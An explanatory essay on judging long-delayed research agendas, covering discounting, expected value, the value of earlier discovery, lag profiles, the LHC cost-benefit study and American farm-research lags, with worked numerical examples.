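# Judging research whose results cannot be used for decades

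## What is being judged, and why does a long delay make it hard?

Some research prepares for situations that may be decades away, such as a technology nobody has built, a resource that will run short, or a hazard that grows slowly. Nobody can use its full results soon, so its funders have to judge it without knowing whether anyone uses the results and whether they work, which is the evidence that settles most such questions.

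Suppose a funder has money for one of two projects. One is theoretical work that will matter only if a certain technology arrives, which the funder guesses will take about forty years. The other improves a method engineers already use, and they could adopt the improvement next year. The theory might turn out to be worth fifty times as much as the improvement, or nothing at all, and the funder will probably have retired before anyone finds out.

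The funder usually judges a research agenda rather than a single paper. An agenda is a connected set of questions that people pursue over years towards a stated use.

### Result, use and need

Three dates matter for such an agenda, and talk of "long-term research" tends to blur them. The date of result is when researchers finish a piece of research. The date of use is when someone can first apply the finished result. The date of need is when the situation arrives for which they meant the research; after that, a solution comes too late. Nobody can apply a result before it exists, so the dates can fall in only three orders. An agenda on deflecting asteroids, with invented years, covers them all:

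- Result, use, need: engineers finish the method in 2035, a rocket that can carry it flies in 2045, and the asteroid is due in 2060.
- Result, need, use: the method is ready in 2035 but the rocket only in 2065, five years after the impact.
- Need, result, use: the asteroid hits in 2060 and engineers finish the method in 2062.

In the second case, the solution came late even though the researchers started early. Nobody can apply the funder's theory until the technology is nearly ready, so the theory would become usable only shortly before it is needed. The work might take five years and then go unused for thirty-five.

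Research with long steps has a different kind of delay. A forester who wants to know how a tree species grows over forty years has to plant the trees and wait. Each year of postponement delays the answer by a year, so the delay itself is a reason to start now. The theorist's results can't be used for forty years either, but that alone is no reason to start now, because the theorist could in principle start thirty years from now and still be ready. It is harder to say whether waiting that long would be safe, since theory also has steps that nobody can hurry.

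Curiosity-driven work has no date by which its results are needed. A mathematician who studies prime numbers because they are interesting may produce something useful a century later, but does not promise any particular use. An aimed agenda, by contrast, rests on the claim that a certain situation will arise and that people will then lack particular knowledge, and a funder can examine that claim and find it wrong.

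### Expected value and discounting

The expected value of an uncertain benefit is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose the theory would be worth 1,000 units of benefit if everything went right, and the funder puts the chance of that at 6%. Its expected value is 60. The engineering improvement would be worth 20 and has a 90% chance of success, so its expected value is 18. These figures are invented, and they leave out any value the theory may have before it is finished, as well as the value of being able to stop funding it later.

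In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks whether the far future is too unpredictable to guide present choices. He finds that the case for far-future work looks robust if people should simply maximise expected value, which he treats as an assumption. On some plausible views of the facts, though, the case depends heavily on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. A 6% chance is far larger than these. Supporters who justify an agenda by a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous benefit have to defend maximising expected value as well as their estimate.

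The theory's 60 would come in forty years and the improvement's 18 next year, so the two can't yet be compared directly. At 3% interest, 100 invested today grows to 103 in a year, so 100 received next year is worth 100 ÷ 1.03, or about 97, today. A benefit of 100 fifty years away is divided by 1.03 fifty times, which gives 100 ÷ 1.03⁵⁰, or about 23. The yearly percentage is the discount rate, and the fraction left over, here 0.23, is the discount factor. Greaves's *Discounting for climate change* defines the discount factor as the most consumption worth giving up today for one more unit at the later time.

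| Discount rate | 100 in 50 years | The theory (60 in 40 years) | The improvement (18 in 1 year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.8 | 40.3 | 17.8 |
| 3% | 22.8 | 18.4 | 17.5 |
| 7% | 3.4 | 4.0 | 16.8 |

At 1% the theory is worth more than twice as much as the improvement. At 3% they are worth nearly the same, and at 7% the theory is worth about a quarter as much, even though the research is the same in every row.

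A common starting point for setting the discount rate is the Ramsey rule, which adds two reasons for discounting. The first is pure time preference, which reduces the weight of later well-being by a fixed percentage each year merely because it is later. The second is a wealth effect, meaning that an extra unit of consumption adds less to people's lives if they grow richer. The wealth effect equals the growth rate of consumption times a number for how fast extra consumption loses value (at 1, a unit counts half as much for someone twice as rich). If pure time preference is 0.5%, growth is 1.5% and that number is 1, the discount rate is 2%.

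For *Discounting disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed over 200 academics who had published on the subject, and the median answer was also 2%. More than three-quarters found 2% acceptable, though individual recommendations ran from 0 to 10% and most of the experts did not follow the simple Ramsey rule. The best-known disagreement is an older one between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus. Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change had a central rate of 1.4%, while Nordhaus had a long-term rate of 4.5%. A benefit of 100 in fifty years is worth 50 today at Stern's rate and 11 at Nordhaus's.

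Appraisers apply the same arithmetic to research itself. *Sustainability Assessment of Future Accelerators* (2025), on the large machines of particle physics, cites 2023 guidelines that set a general discount rate of 3.2% but allow about 2.5% for projects that are very long-term and low-risk, as research infrastructure can be. The lower rate raises the present value of a benefit fifty years away by about 40%, but a speculative agenda could hardly qualify as low-risk. The same work describes a useful check, the internal rate of return, which is the discount rate at which a project breaks even. If spending 10 today brings an expected 100 in fifty years, the internal rate is about 4.7%, and anyone who discounts at a higher rate should decline.

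### When the rate itself is uncertain

Nobody knows which discount rate will be right for the next fifty years. Suppose 1% and 7% are equally likely. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, showed that we should average the discount factors rather than the rates. A benefit of 100 in fifty years is worth 60.8 today at 1% and 3.4 at 7%, so on average it is worth 32.1, which is equivalent to discounting at a constant rate of about 2.3%. Averaging the rates would give 4% and a present value of 14, less than half as much.

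The effective rate falls further as the period lengthens. For the same pair of rates, it is 3.5% over ten years, 1.7% over a hundred and 1.4% over two hundred. This happens because each scenario's weight in the average is its probability times its discount factor, and compounding shrinks that factor much faster when the rate is high. By year fifty, the 7% scenario accounts for only about a twentieth of the remaining value. In the limit, only the scenario with the lowest rate has any weight, which is the conclusion Weitzman put in his title.

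Averaging the projects' values instead of the discount rates reverses the funder's decision. At the average rate of 4%, the theory is worth 12.5 and the improvement 17.3. Averaging each project's two possible values raises the theory to about 22 and leaves the improvement at 17.3.

The argument holds only if the uncertainty lasts. If each year's rate came from a fresh toss of the coin, high and low years would cancel out and the effective rate would stay at 3.9% forever. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) bases its case for lower rates on persistence, and measures the effect using two centuries of American interest rates. Weitzman also assumed that the payoff is uncorrelated with the state of the world, which may well be false for research into a new technology. If the technology arrives mainly in futures of fast growth, and fast growth brings high rates, the benefit comes in the scenarios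 that discounting shrinks most. In the extreme case where the technology arrives only in the 7% future and the overall chance stays at 6%, the theory's value drops from 22 to 4. Weitzman expected his basic point to survive such complications. Perhaps it does for a sea wall, but that is much less certain for a technology that itself drives growth.

Where the conditions hold, the effect can be very large. *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) estimates the damage from one more tonne of carbon at $9.8 with a constant rate of 7.28%, and at $145 with a rate that starts there and declines. The approach goes back to *Gamma Discounting* (2001), in which Weitzman surveyed 2,160 economists and found that their disagreement alone makes the effective rate fall, even if they all believe in a constant rate. But as Drupp and colleagues point out, nobody knows whether those economists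 were forecasting returns or giving ethical advice, and averaging forecasts is easier to justify than averaging ethical views.

Governments have taken up the idea. Britain's finance ministry, HM Treasury, wrote declining discount rates into its appraisal manual, the Green Book, with 3.5% at first, 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that. In 2026 the government cut the headline rate to 3% after an independent review by Freeman and Groom, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026). According to the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and promised to revisit the rate every five years. Freeman and Groom had both worked on *Discounting disentangled* and on a report for an earlier Treasury review, published in 2018, so there is a gap between result and use even for research that a ministry commissions. In Times Higher Education's *Wider societal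 impact ‘is the reason we became academics’* (2026), the economists spoke of years' worth of work.

### Later generations, and the limits of the method

The sharpest dispute is over pure time preference, which gives people's welfare less weight merely because it comes later. Opponents see no more reason to count someone less for being born later than for being born far away, and zero was the most common answer among Drupp and colleagues' experts. Defenders reply that without it the living would have to make almost unlimited sacrifices for a long future, or that people may rightly favour those close to them. The philosopher Joseph Heath has defended a positive rate against the standard objections. Other economists would rather base the rate on market returns, since a fund that earns 4.5% leaves later generations more than a project that earns 2%. The experts' median for pure time preference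 was 0.5% and their mean was 1.1%, so there is no consensus on the figure. Someone has to choose it, and *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) notes that in practice researchers do, although they could in principle ask the public.

*Science for the far future* (2025), a Dutch-language article on climate policy, argues that long-term policy cannot rest on cost-benefit analysis alone, because the method loses its ethical justification once later generations bear the consequences and its predictive power as uncertainties accumulate. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, goes further and calls a social discount rate "unhelpful and misleading" for climate policy, partly on the grounds that the wealth effect does not fit the most important long-term costs. The same doubt applies to research meant to prevent a disaster, since the disaster might leave its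 victims poorer than people are now.

A funder can also choose without settling on a single rate. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026), which calls the debate over the rate unresolved, describes a rule that minimises maximum regret. The funder works out the most that each option could fall short of the best available choice, then picks the option for which that amount is smallest. In the table above, the largest shortfall is 22.5 for the improvement, if the right rate is 1%, and 12.8 for the theory, if it is 7%. The rule therefore favours the theory, but this result assumes the 6% chance of success.

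### Four unknowns

Four questions stand behind that 6%, and the same four stand behind any judgement of a distant agenda.

The need for the research may never arise, because the technology may not work or nobody may want it. Suppose the chance that the need arises is 50%. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a model of human extinction, handles a similar doubt through the discount rate. With a steady population, a constant yearly chance of extinction reduces the discount factor by that percentage each year, because there may be nobody left to benefit. Future people themselves count for no less. A yearly chance that engineers abandon the technology works the same way. If that chance is 2%, the probability that they have not abandoned it after forty years is about 45%. A funder who includes this risk in both the discount rate and the 50% estimate counts it twice.

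The theory's value depends on when the need for it arises. Discounted at 3% a year, its value of 60 falls to 33 if the need comes in twenty years and to 10 if it comes in sixty. If the need comes before the result, the theory is worth nothing.

Theorists can only write for the technology as they imagine it, and the one that engineers eventually build may raise other problems. Suppose the chance that the work will fit the real technology is 30%.

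Research should be judged by its counterfactual value, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. If others would have finished the same theory well before it was needed, the funding only produced the result sooner. Suppose there is a 40% chance that nobody else would have finished it in time.

Multiplying 50%, 30% and 40% gives the 6%, provided each chance is conditional on the earlier ones. None of the three comes from a measurement. If each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the product could be anywhere from 0.75% to 48%, a sixty-four-fold range. Moving the discount rate from 1% to 7% changes the theory's value tenfold, so the choice of rate, though debated in journals for decades, is a smaller problem for this funder than the uncertainty in the three chances.

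Tarsney's work on longtermism distinguishes two pessimistic claims about the far future. The first is that even fully informed people could do nothing substantial to improve it. The second is that useful actions exist, but nobody can tell them from useless or harmful ones. A funder troubled by the second claim can at least look for better information, though Tarsney also cites evidence that forecasts become markedly less accurate the further ahead they reach.

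The four answers also depend on one another. A technology that looks certain to arrive attracts other researchers, so a funder who raises their estimate of the chance that it arrives should usually lower their estimate of the chance that nobody else will do the work. Theory that nobody else will write is often for a technology that few people expect.

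## How is the value of an early result calculated when its use comes late and in parts?

The funder of the theory guessed a 40% chance that nobody else would finish it in time. In making that guess, the funder treated other people's work as all or nothing. Often others would finish eventually, and the funding would change only the date.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) that a discovery moves information from a later date to an earlier one. The discovery's value is therefore the value of having the information sooner, which may be far less than the value of the information itself.

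Bostrom introduces the argument with a colleague's joke that the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner could have accomplished something important and didn't. His point is that even an important theorem saves the world only a little time if someone else would soon have proved it, and the winner might have saved more time by working on another problem. Bostrom thinks a slightly earlier solution is most likely to be very valuable when people put it to use at once. If they only build more theory on it, the time saved matters only if that theory is important and urgent. In a footnote he adds that he is only suggesting that some of the best minds might move to problems where a little time makes a difference, not asking everyone to give up pure mathematics.

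The argument counts strongly against distant research. Suppose nobody can use a result until year 40, and others would find it by year 35. Researchers who finish it in year 5 bring it forward by 30 years, but nobody could have applied it in any of those years, so the early result is worth nothing in itself.

That verdict depends on being sure when the others will finish. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they finish by year 35 and a 20% chance that they take until year 45. The early result then has a 20% chance of bringing its use forward by five years, or one year on average. If a year of use is worth 100, the early result is worth 100 before discounting, or about 29 at a discount rate of 3%.

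The calculation changes again when the need arrives all at once. If an asteroid is due to hit Earth in 2060, a deflection method finished in 2050 is worth no more than one finished in 2055 (leaving aside the time to build the rocket), but one finished in 2061 is worth nothing. When nobody knows the date of the need, the method's expected value falls gradually with delay, because each extra year slightly lowers the chance of being in time.

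Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned the idea of gaining time into a formula. If researchers will be spending R dollars a year on a problem when they solve it, one extra dollar today brings the solution forward by 1/R of a year. If R is $5 billion, that is about six thousandths of a second. The expected value of the dollar is the time gained multiplied by the value of having the solution a year sooner, averaged over the years in which the solution might come.

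His rough version is pB ÷ (R × ln(y/z)), where B is the yearly benefit of a solution, R is yearly spending, z is total spending so far, and p is the chance of success before total spending reaches y. For nuclear fusion, he assumes spending of $5 billion a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year and a 50% chance of success before total spending has grown a hundredfold. Since ln(100) is about 4.6, each dollar has an expected benefit of about $22. A second, usually smaller benefit is that other funders no longer need to spend their last dollar on the problem and can use it elsewhere.

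Cotton-Barratt lists his assumptions, including that the solution arrives all at once and that other funders don't react to the extra dollar. He also assumes that gaining a year is worth the same today whenever the solution comes. That can't hold for a theory that can't be used until the technology exists, because the first thirty years gained may be worth nothing and the next five a great deal.

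### Results that other results depend on

In *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) expected Bostrom's argument to anger his colleagues but called it wise and balanced. The best objection he could think of was that mathematics is valuable more for the process of discovery by ordinary human minds than for the theorems. He rejected this objection because hardly anyone outside the profession can enjoy the proofs, and accepting it comes close to asking taxpayers to pay for mathematicians' pleasure.

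A reader of his blog, whom he addresses as Bo, had a stronger objection. Bo wrote that scientific results get most of their usefulness from the other results they combine with. Google's search engine originally relied on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about matrices from a little over a century ago. If mathematicians had found the theorem fifty years later, Google would have lost nothing, but a delay of two hundred years would have mattered. More than three centuries passed between the discovery of Fermat's little theorem and its use in encryption. Valuing research by the time it saves therefore requires knowing when people will need the result. Bo thought this was clear in some cases, such as a treatment for Ebola or new antibiotics, but usually not.

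Häggström agreed that the matter is dreadfully complex, but replied that researchers choose their problems anyway and have to do so under uncertainty, as with everything else in life.

The Google case fits Bostrom's argument well, since proving the theorem fifty years later would not have affected the search engine. But it leaves out everyone else who used the theorem in the meantime. A delay could have held up each of them, and some of their results may have been steps toward something urgent.

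Whether finishing an early step sooner also brings the later ones forward depends on what else they need. Suppose a usable method takes four steps of ten years each, and each step needs the one before. If researchers finish the first step five years early and the others follow at once, the method arrives in year 35 instead of year 40. If the third step also needs an instrument that will not be available until year 20, the researchers wait five years for it and the method still arrives in year 40.

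Early results can also redirect other people's work. *Superintelligence 29*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, calls this effect replaceability. Whoever would have solved the problem later now does something else, which a third person might have done, and so on. Early results can also increase or reduce funding. Cotton-Barratt notes that progress may attract newcomers to a field or persuade other funders that they can contribute less.

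A result that rules out an approach may be especially useful here. If a theorist proves in year 5 that a popular design can never work, and ten engineers would each have spent two years on it, the proof saves twenty years of work decades before the technology exists. Bostrom's argument already allows for this benefit, because people use the proof at once, but it is easy to forget when someone describes the agenda by its final use.

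### Comparing two histories

All these effects fit into one sum. For each future year, estimate how useful the research would be if the agenda goes ahead, and subtract how useful the same kind of knowledge would be if it doesn't. Multiply the difference by the probability that the need behind that use arises, discount it, and add up the years:

V = Σ Pₜ × (Wₜ − Nₜ) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

In this formula, t is the number of years from now, Wₜ is usefulness in year t with the agenda, Nₜ is usefulness without it, Pₜ is the probability of the need, and r is the discount rate. The funder then compares V with the cost.

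Wₜ is a path over time, which may start low, rise and eventually fall. For one year's research, this path is called the lag profile, and it shows how the research's usefulness is spread over later years, from first use through its peak to obsolescence. An agenda that runs for twenty years has twenty lag profiles, each starting a year after the last. Economists have measured lag profiles for several fields, but the numbers below are invented.

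Suppose a research agenda aims at a technology that will arrive in year 40. From year 10, its first results help engineers with existing machines, which is worth 5 a year. Better tools follow in year 25 and are worth 25 a year, and the full result is worth 100 a year from year 40. Without the agenda, other researchers would produce equally good tools by year 35 and the full result by year 45.

| Years | With the agenda | Without it | Gain per year | Total gain | Total gain at 3% |
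|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–24 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 75 | 46 |
| 25–34 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 250 | 105 |
| 35–39 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40–44 | 100 | 25 | 75 | 375 | 108 |
| 45 onwards | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All years | | | | 700 | 259 |

At a 3% discount rate, the "with" column is worth about 1,245 today, but about 986 of that would come anyway, so the agenda adds about 259. A funder who forgot to subtract the second history would value the agenda at about five times that amount.

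Gains before year 35 make up 46% of the undiscounted total and 58% of the discounted one. A higher discount rate increases this share further. At 7%, the agenda is worth only 81, and 73% of that comes before year 35.

The table also contains Bostrom's case. If other researchers would have the full result ready by year 40, the gain in years 40–44 disappears, and finishing the full result early is worth nothing in itself. The agenda would still be worth 151 at 3%, because people could use its incomplete results.

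So far the table assumes that every need arises. If the technology has only a 30% chance of arriving, and the earlier uses don't depend on it, the last gain falls from 108 to 33 and the total to 183, of which about 82% comes before year 35. But if the early tools were useful only to people preparing for the same technology, the 30% would apply to every row, the total would fall to 78 and the early share would stay at 58%.

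Matt Clancy applied the same subtraction to science as a whole in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023). He compared the expected course of the world with one in which science stops for a year, and estimated that the average dollar spent on science does about seventy times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In his model, all the benefits come after one fixed delay. He notes that they would really be spread over many years, but assumes that this makes little difference.

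For discounting alone, he is probably right. For example, a lag profile might begin in year 10, peak in the twenties and end in year 39, with a total usefulness of 100 and an average delay of 24.5 years. Discounted at 3%, it would be worth 49.5 today, or 48.5 if all the usefulness came at the average date. For a single agenda, though, the simplification can leave out most of the value. A funder who assumed that the agenda in the table had no use before year 40 would miss the 58% of its value that comes earlier.

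### When by-products carry the estimate

If there is a 30% chance that the agenda will be needed, more than four-fifths of its value comes from helping engineers with other machines, so it may deserve its funding mainly for uses that nobody designed it for.

*Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider* (Florio, Forte and Sirtori, 2016) estimates the costs and benefits of the world's highest-energy particle accelerator, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. Physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012, but nobody can say what practical use that knowledge will have, so the study counts the future uses of the collider's discoveries as zero. It also describes the benefit of having the knowledge earlier than otherwise as unknown, so the estimate leaves out the quantity that Bostrom thinks should decide the matter.

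The collider's benefits still exceeded its costs, by €16.4 billion to €13.5 billion. About a third of the benefits came from training students and young researchers, and another third from technological spillovers, mostly free software. Around 25,000 people outside physics, mostly in finance, were using the data-analysis program ROOT in 2013, and medical researchers use another program, GEANT4, to simulate how radiation damages DNA.

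The surplus depends on an uncertain item, the €3.2 billion that people would pay simply to know that the discoveries exist. The economists estimated this amount from 1,027 questionnaires, mostly filled in by university students in four countries. Without it, the benefits are €13.2 billion, slightly less than the costs. The estimate could also be too low, because the economists assumed that people without higher education would pay nothing.

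The value of by-products, too, depends on what people would have used or done without them. Florio and colleagues assumed that ROOT saves each user between €1,000 and €2,000 a year. A user who would otherwise have chosen R, a free statistics program, saves nothing, while one who would have bought the most expensive commercial licence saves €17,000. Similarly, the students would have trained somewhere else, so only the difference in value between the two kinds of training counts.

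*Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN* (2015) objects that scientific publications account for less than 2% of the benefits, which is too little for a discovery that won a Nobel Prize. It also doubts whether anyone can value new basic knowledge in purely economic terms. By-products dominate the estimated benefits partly because economists know how to count them. The collider's figures are good evidence that by-products can nearly pay for a large project, but they don't show whether the physics is worth less than the software.

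Zero is a cautious estimate of the future value of discoveries only if that value can't be negative, as Florio and colleagues assume. *The Social Value of Dark Energy* (2023) applies the same method to a project in cosmology, but it uses zero because the value could turn out positive or negative.

Häggström dismissed the idea that the process of discovery matters more than the result. But training is part of that process, and employers outside science pay for it. This doesn't justify every agenda, because a funder who wants trained people or useful software can pay for those directly. An ordinary engineering project that brought benefits of 200 for the same money would be worth more than the agenda in the example, which is worth 183 when the technology has a 30% chance of arriving.

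### What half a solution is worth

The value of the early years depends on how usefulness grows as researchers make progress. Suppose a problem takes 1,000 units of work, its full solution is worth 100, and researchers have done half the work.

| Shape of return | Value of the first 500 units | Value of the last 500 units | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 50 | 50 | A catalogue of dangerous asteroids |
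| Threshold | 0 | 100 | A method for deflecting one |
| Logarithmic | 90 | 10 | A field with many separate problems |

When returns are additive, each piece of the work is useful on its own. An astronomer who has done half the work of cataloguing dangerous asteroids has provided about half the warning if the asteroids are equally hard to find and equally important. If the largest ones are the easiest to find and the most dangerous, the first half of the work provides more than half the value.

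With threshold returns, research cannot be used until it is complete. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* models a problem as having a difficulty D, so that researchers solve it completely once they have spent D and not at all before then. Half a method for deflecting an asteroid cannot be used, but it still has some value if others might finish it. Suppose the first 500 units raise the chance of a complete method before the date of need from 20% to 60%. Those units are then worth 40% of the value of having a complete method by that date, even though nobody can use the results yet. A funder who plans to stop halfway should find out who would take over and whether they could understand the notes.

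Progress on a threshold problem is easy to misjudge. The Global Priorities Project points out that one of a problem's ten sub-questions may account for essentially all the difficulty. Answering the other nine would then help very little, even though researchers might seem to be 90% finished.

With logarithmic returns, every doubling of total work adds the same amount of value. There are about ten doublings between 1 and 1,000 units of work, so the last one, from 500 to 1,000, adds about a tenth of the value. Researchers reach half the value after 32 units. Cotton-Barratt's version of this rule is that benefits are proportional to the logarithm of resources plus a constant.

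Cotton-Barratt also explains why whole fields might follow the logarithmic rule. Suppose a field has ten problems that take about 1 unit of work each, ten that take about 10 and ten that take about 100, and that hard problems are on average worth no more than easy ones. Researchers who start with the easiest spend 10 units on the first group, 100 on the second and 1,000 on the third, and get about the same benefit from each group. The pattern holds roughly even if they choose less well. In one simulation, he gave a field 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, and had researchers work on all of them at once. As total work rose from 200 to 1,000 units, the return on an extra unit fell to about a quarter of its earlier level, while the logarithmic rule predicts a fifth.

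The rule does not hold near the beginning and end of a field, or where one discovery is worth far more than all the others. A research agenda aimed at one distant technology may well be such a case. If so, the early problems are only steps towards the one that matters, and the threshold model fits better.

A threshold problem can also have a logarithmic curve when its difficulty is unknown. Suppose the difficulty could plausibly be anything from x to y, and is equally likely to fall within each doubling in that range. The chance of success after researchers have spent z is then ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x). If x is 1 and y is 1,000, spending 500 gives a 90% chance of success.

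A 90% chance of a complete solution has the same expected value as a guaranteed 90% of one, so the funder can't distinguish the two cases by expected value when making the grant. After 500 units of work, the field of many problems has delivered most of its benefits, and people are using them. The single problem has by then either been solved completely or yielded nothing, in which case the researchers have learned that it was one of the harder ones.

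In the worked example, the value depends greatly on whether incomplete results are useful. If only the full result were useful, the agenda would gain 100 a year in years 40–44 and nothing before. Discounted at 3%, that is worth 145, or 43 with a 30% chance of need, compared with 183 when the incomplete results are useful. A funder can check this part of an estimate before funding the research by asking who would use the first results and what for.

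### Adding up several projects

Even when each project's value is correct, the sum of those values may differ from the projects' combined value. Häggström gives the example of Svante Linusson and Johan Wästlund, who announced a proof of a well-known problem, Parisi's conjecture, on the same day as another group that had used a different method. Suppose that without either proof mathematicians would have needed another ten years, and that a second proof adds nothing to the first. By Bostrom's measure, each group's work was worthless because the other group's proof arrived on the same day, even though together they gained ten years.

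Häggström found this strange. He wrote that many things, such as a hot dog and a bun, are worth more together than apart, but each of these papers already contained everything people wanted.

Complementary parts cause the opposite error. A deflection method and the rocket that carries it may be worth 100 together and nothing apart. The theorists and the engineers each take the other's part for granted, so each group claims the full 100 for its own. Adding the two claims gives 200, which is double the actual value.

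The safest way to avoid both errors is to value the whole set of projects first. To divide the credit, game theorists use the Shapley value, which is the average of what a participant adds across every order in which the participants could have joined. It gives each group of mathematicians five of the ten years, and the method and the rocket 50 each. But calculating it requires knowing the value of every combination of projects, which is rarely possible in research.

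A funder deciding on the next grant needs instead to estimate what the grant adds, given what others will probably do. Suppose two teams attempt the same proof independently, each with a 50% chance of success. If one team will work on it anyway, funding the other raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 50% to 75%. With ten years at stake, the expected gain is 2.5 years. Without the rival team, it would be five years.

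The same gap between the parts and the whole helps explain how science can have very high returns when a single theorem adds so little. In Clancy's comparison, all science stops for a year, so there are no rivals to catch up, and incomes stay about 0.25% lower in every later year. He also assumes that additional science is about as valuable as the average science done today, which may be far too generous for a small grant in a crowded field.

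### When usefulness ends or turns negative

Results also stop being useful after a time. Florio and colleagues assumed that a user would most likely keep the ROOT program for three to ten years, and never for more than twenty. If engineers in the worked example replaced the agenda's first tools after five years, the undiscounted gain in years 10–24 would fall from 75 to 25.

The estimate counts the full result only for the years when the agenda is ahead of everyone else. If a new kind of machine made the result obsolete in year 60, the estimate wouldn't change, because others would have had the same result since year 45. If the machine came in year 42, the gain from the full result would fall from 375 to 150. A distant agenda can therefore lose much of its value because of a change that would hardly affect the total usefulness of the knowledge if the change came a few years later.

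Incomplete results may also do harm. Engineers might rely on a half-finished theory to judge a design safe when the finished theory would have revealed its flaw. If the first results in the example subtract 5 a year in years 10–24 instead of adding 5, the agenda's value at a 3% discount rate falls from 259 to 168. Even the original figure of 5 might be an average of good and bad outcomes. Results with a three-in-four chance of adding 10 a year and a one-in-four chance of subtracting 10 also have an expected value of 5 a year. A funder who can test the early results before anyone relies on them could avoid the bad outcome and raise the expected value to 7.5 a year.

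Correct results can also do harm, and the harm can come before the benefits. Clancy worries about advances in biology that would let small groups design deadly viruses. The danger may begin as soon as leading countries have the technology, because a pandemic crosses borders quickly, while useful technologies take a long time to reach most of the world. In his preferred model, a year of science is worth having as long as these dangers add less than about 0.12% to everyone's yearly risk of death. He derives much lower figures from a forecasting tournament, about 0.002% from skilled general forecasters and 0.04% from biosecurity experts.

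On those figures the benefits clearly exceed the harms, but the figures leave out the chance that a pandemic ends civilisation. Once Clancy includes it, the result depends on how much the long-run future is worth and on which group of forecasters is right. The groups' estimates of the yearly risk of extinction differ by a factor of about 140. Where an agenda could do harm of this kind, the harm should have its own row in the table, because a single figure for net usefulness would hide that the harm may come decades before the benefits.

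## How long does research take to become useful, and how long does it stay useful?

Economists have studied the delay between research and its benefits most closely in American farming. Records of public spending on farm research go back to 1890, and other statistics track farmers' output and their use of land, labour, machinery and materials. The ratio of total output to total input is called multifactor productivity. If research works, productivity rises some years after the spending, so economists can compare the two sets of figures to estimate a lag profile for the whole field.

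Nobody can count knowledge directly, so economists add up past spending instead. They give each year's spending a weight for how much it helps farmers today, and call the sum the knowledge stock:

Kₜ = w₀Rₜ + w₁Rₜ₋₁ + w₂Rₜ₋₂ + …

Here Rₜ is research spending in year t, and w₁₀ is the weight on spending from ten years earlier. Together, the weights form the lag profile of one year's research. Suppose the weights add up to 1 and a government has always spent 100 a year, so the stock is 100. If it spends 200 in a single year and the weight for a 24-year delay is 0.05, then 24 years later the stock will be 105.

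*Research Lags Revisited* (Alston, Pardey and Ruttan, 2008) uses a new crop variety to explain how the benefits of research usually rise and fall over time. Breeders need five to ten years to cross plants, test the results and multiply the seed, and the research brings no benefits during this gestation period. Benefits then grow over another five to ten years as farmers learn whether the variety suits their land and adopt it. They peak 15 to 25 years after the first spending, and decline when pests adapt or breeders produce something better.

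A gamma distribution is a flexible curve that can take this shape. Healthcare Economist's *How does one measure the value of R&D* (2013) plots one in which the weight for a delay of t years is proportional to (t + 1)⁹ × 0.7ᵗ, which peaks at 24 years. Studies of industrial research usually assume, much more simply, that knowledge is most useful in the year of the spending and then loses a fixed percentage of its value each year, often 15%.

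| | Gamma curve, cut off at year 50 | 15% yearly decline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of total effect by year 10 | 1% | 83% |
| Share by year 20 | 25% | 97% |
| Share by year 35 | 85% | over 99% |
| Value today of a total benefit of 100, discounted at 3% | 47 | 86 |
| The same, discounted at 7% | 19 | 73 |

At 7%, the same total benefit is worth almost four times as much on the industrial assumption as on the gamma curve.

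### What the farm records show

Alston, Pardey, Matthew Andersen and Jennifer James compared farm productivity in 48 states from 1949 to 2002 with public spending on research and advice to farmers since 1890. The spending figures had to start earlier because farmers in 1949 were still using the results of research from decades before. They preferred a curve that spreads the effects of spending over 50 years, with a peak in year 24 and most of the effect over by year 35. At a 3% discount rate, an extra dollar of a state's spending brought average benefits of $21 within the state and $32 across the country, since farmers elsewhere used the results too.

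The estimated peak depends on the form of the equation. It is year 24 if the equation relates the logarithm of productivity to the logarithm of the knowledge stock, but year 13 if the equation uses the plain figures. The economists preferred the logarithmic version because it did better in statistical tests and agreed with what they already believed about research.

The evidence that farm research has large benefits is stronger than the evidence for when those benefits peak. Productivity growth since 1949 accounted for 61% of the value of farm output in 2002, or $106.9 billion. Public spending on farm research was $4.62 billion in 2006. If public research had caused a tenth of the growth, its benefit in 2002 would have been more than twice the 2006 spending.

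Histories of particular inventions also suggest long delays. In 1917 Donald Jones, a plant breeder in Connecticut, developed a practical way to produce hybrid corn seed, but commercial planting took off only in the early 1930s. Iowa's farmers went from 10% hybrid corn to 90% in the four years after 1936, while Alabama's had to wait for hybrids that suited their conditions. Hybrids did not cover almost all of the country's corn land until 1960. Tractors also spread slowly. Fewer than 5% of farms had one before 1920, and the share levelled off at almost 90% only in the early 1970s. Tractors had changed a great deal by then.

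The length of such a delay depends on which event it is counted from. Insect-resistant corn went on sale in the United States in 1997, 16 years after its developer, Monsanto, set up a molecular biology group. Other scientists had published the sequence of the gene for insect resistance in 1986. A Japanese scientist had discovered the bacterium that carries the gene in 1901, when nobody was trying to modify corn in this way, and the delay counted from that discovery is 96 years.

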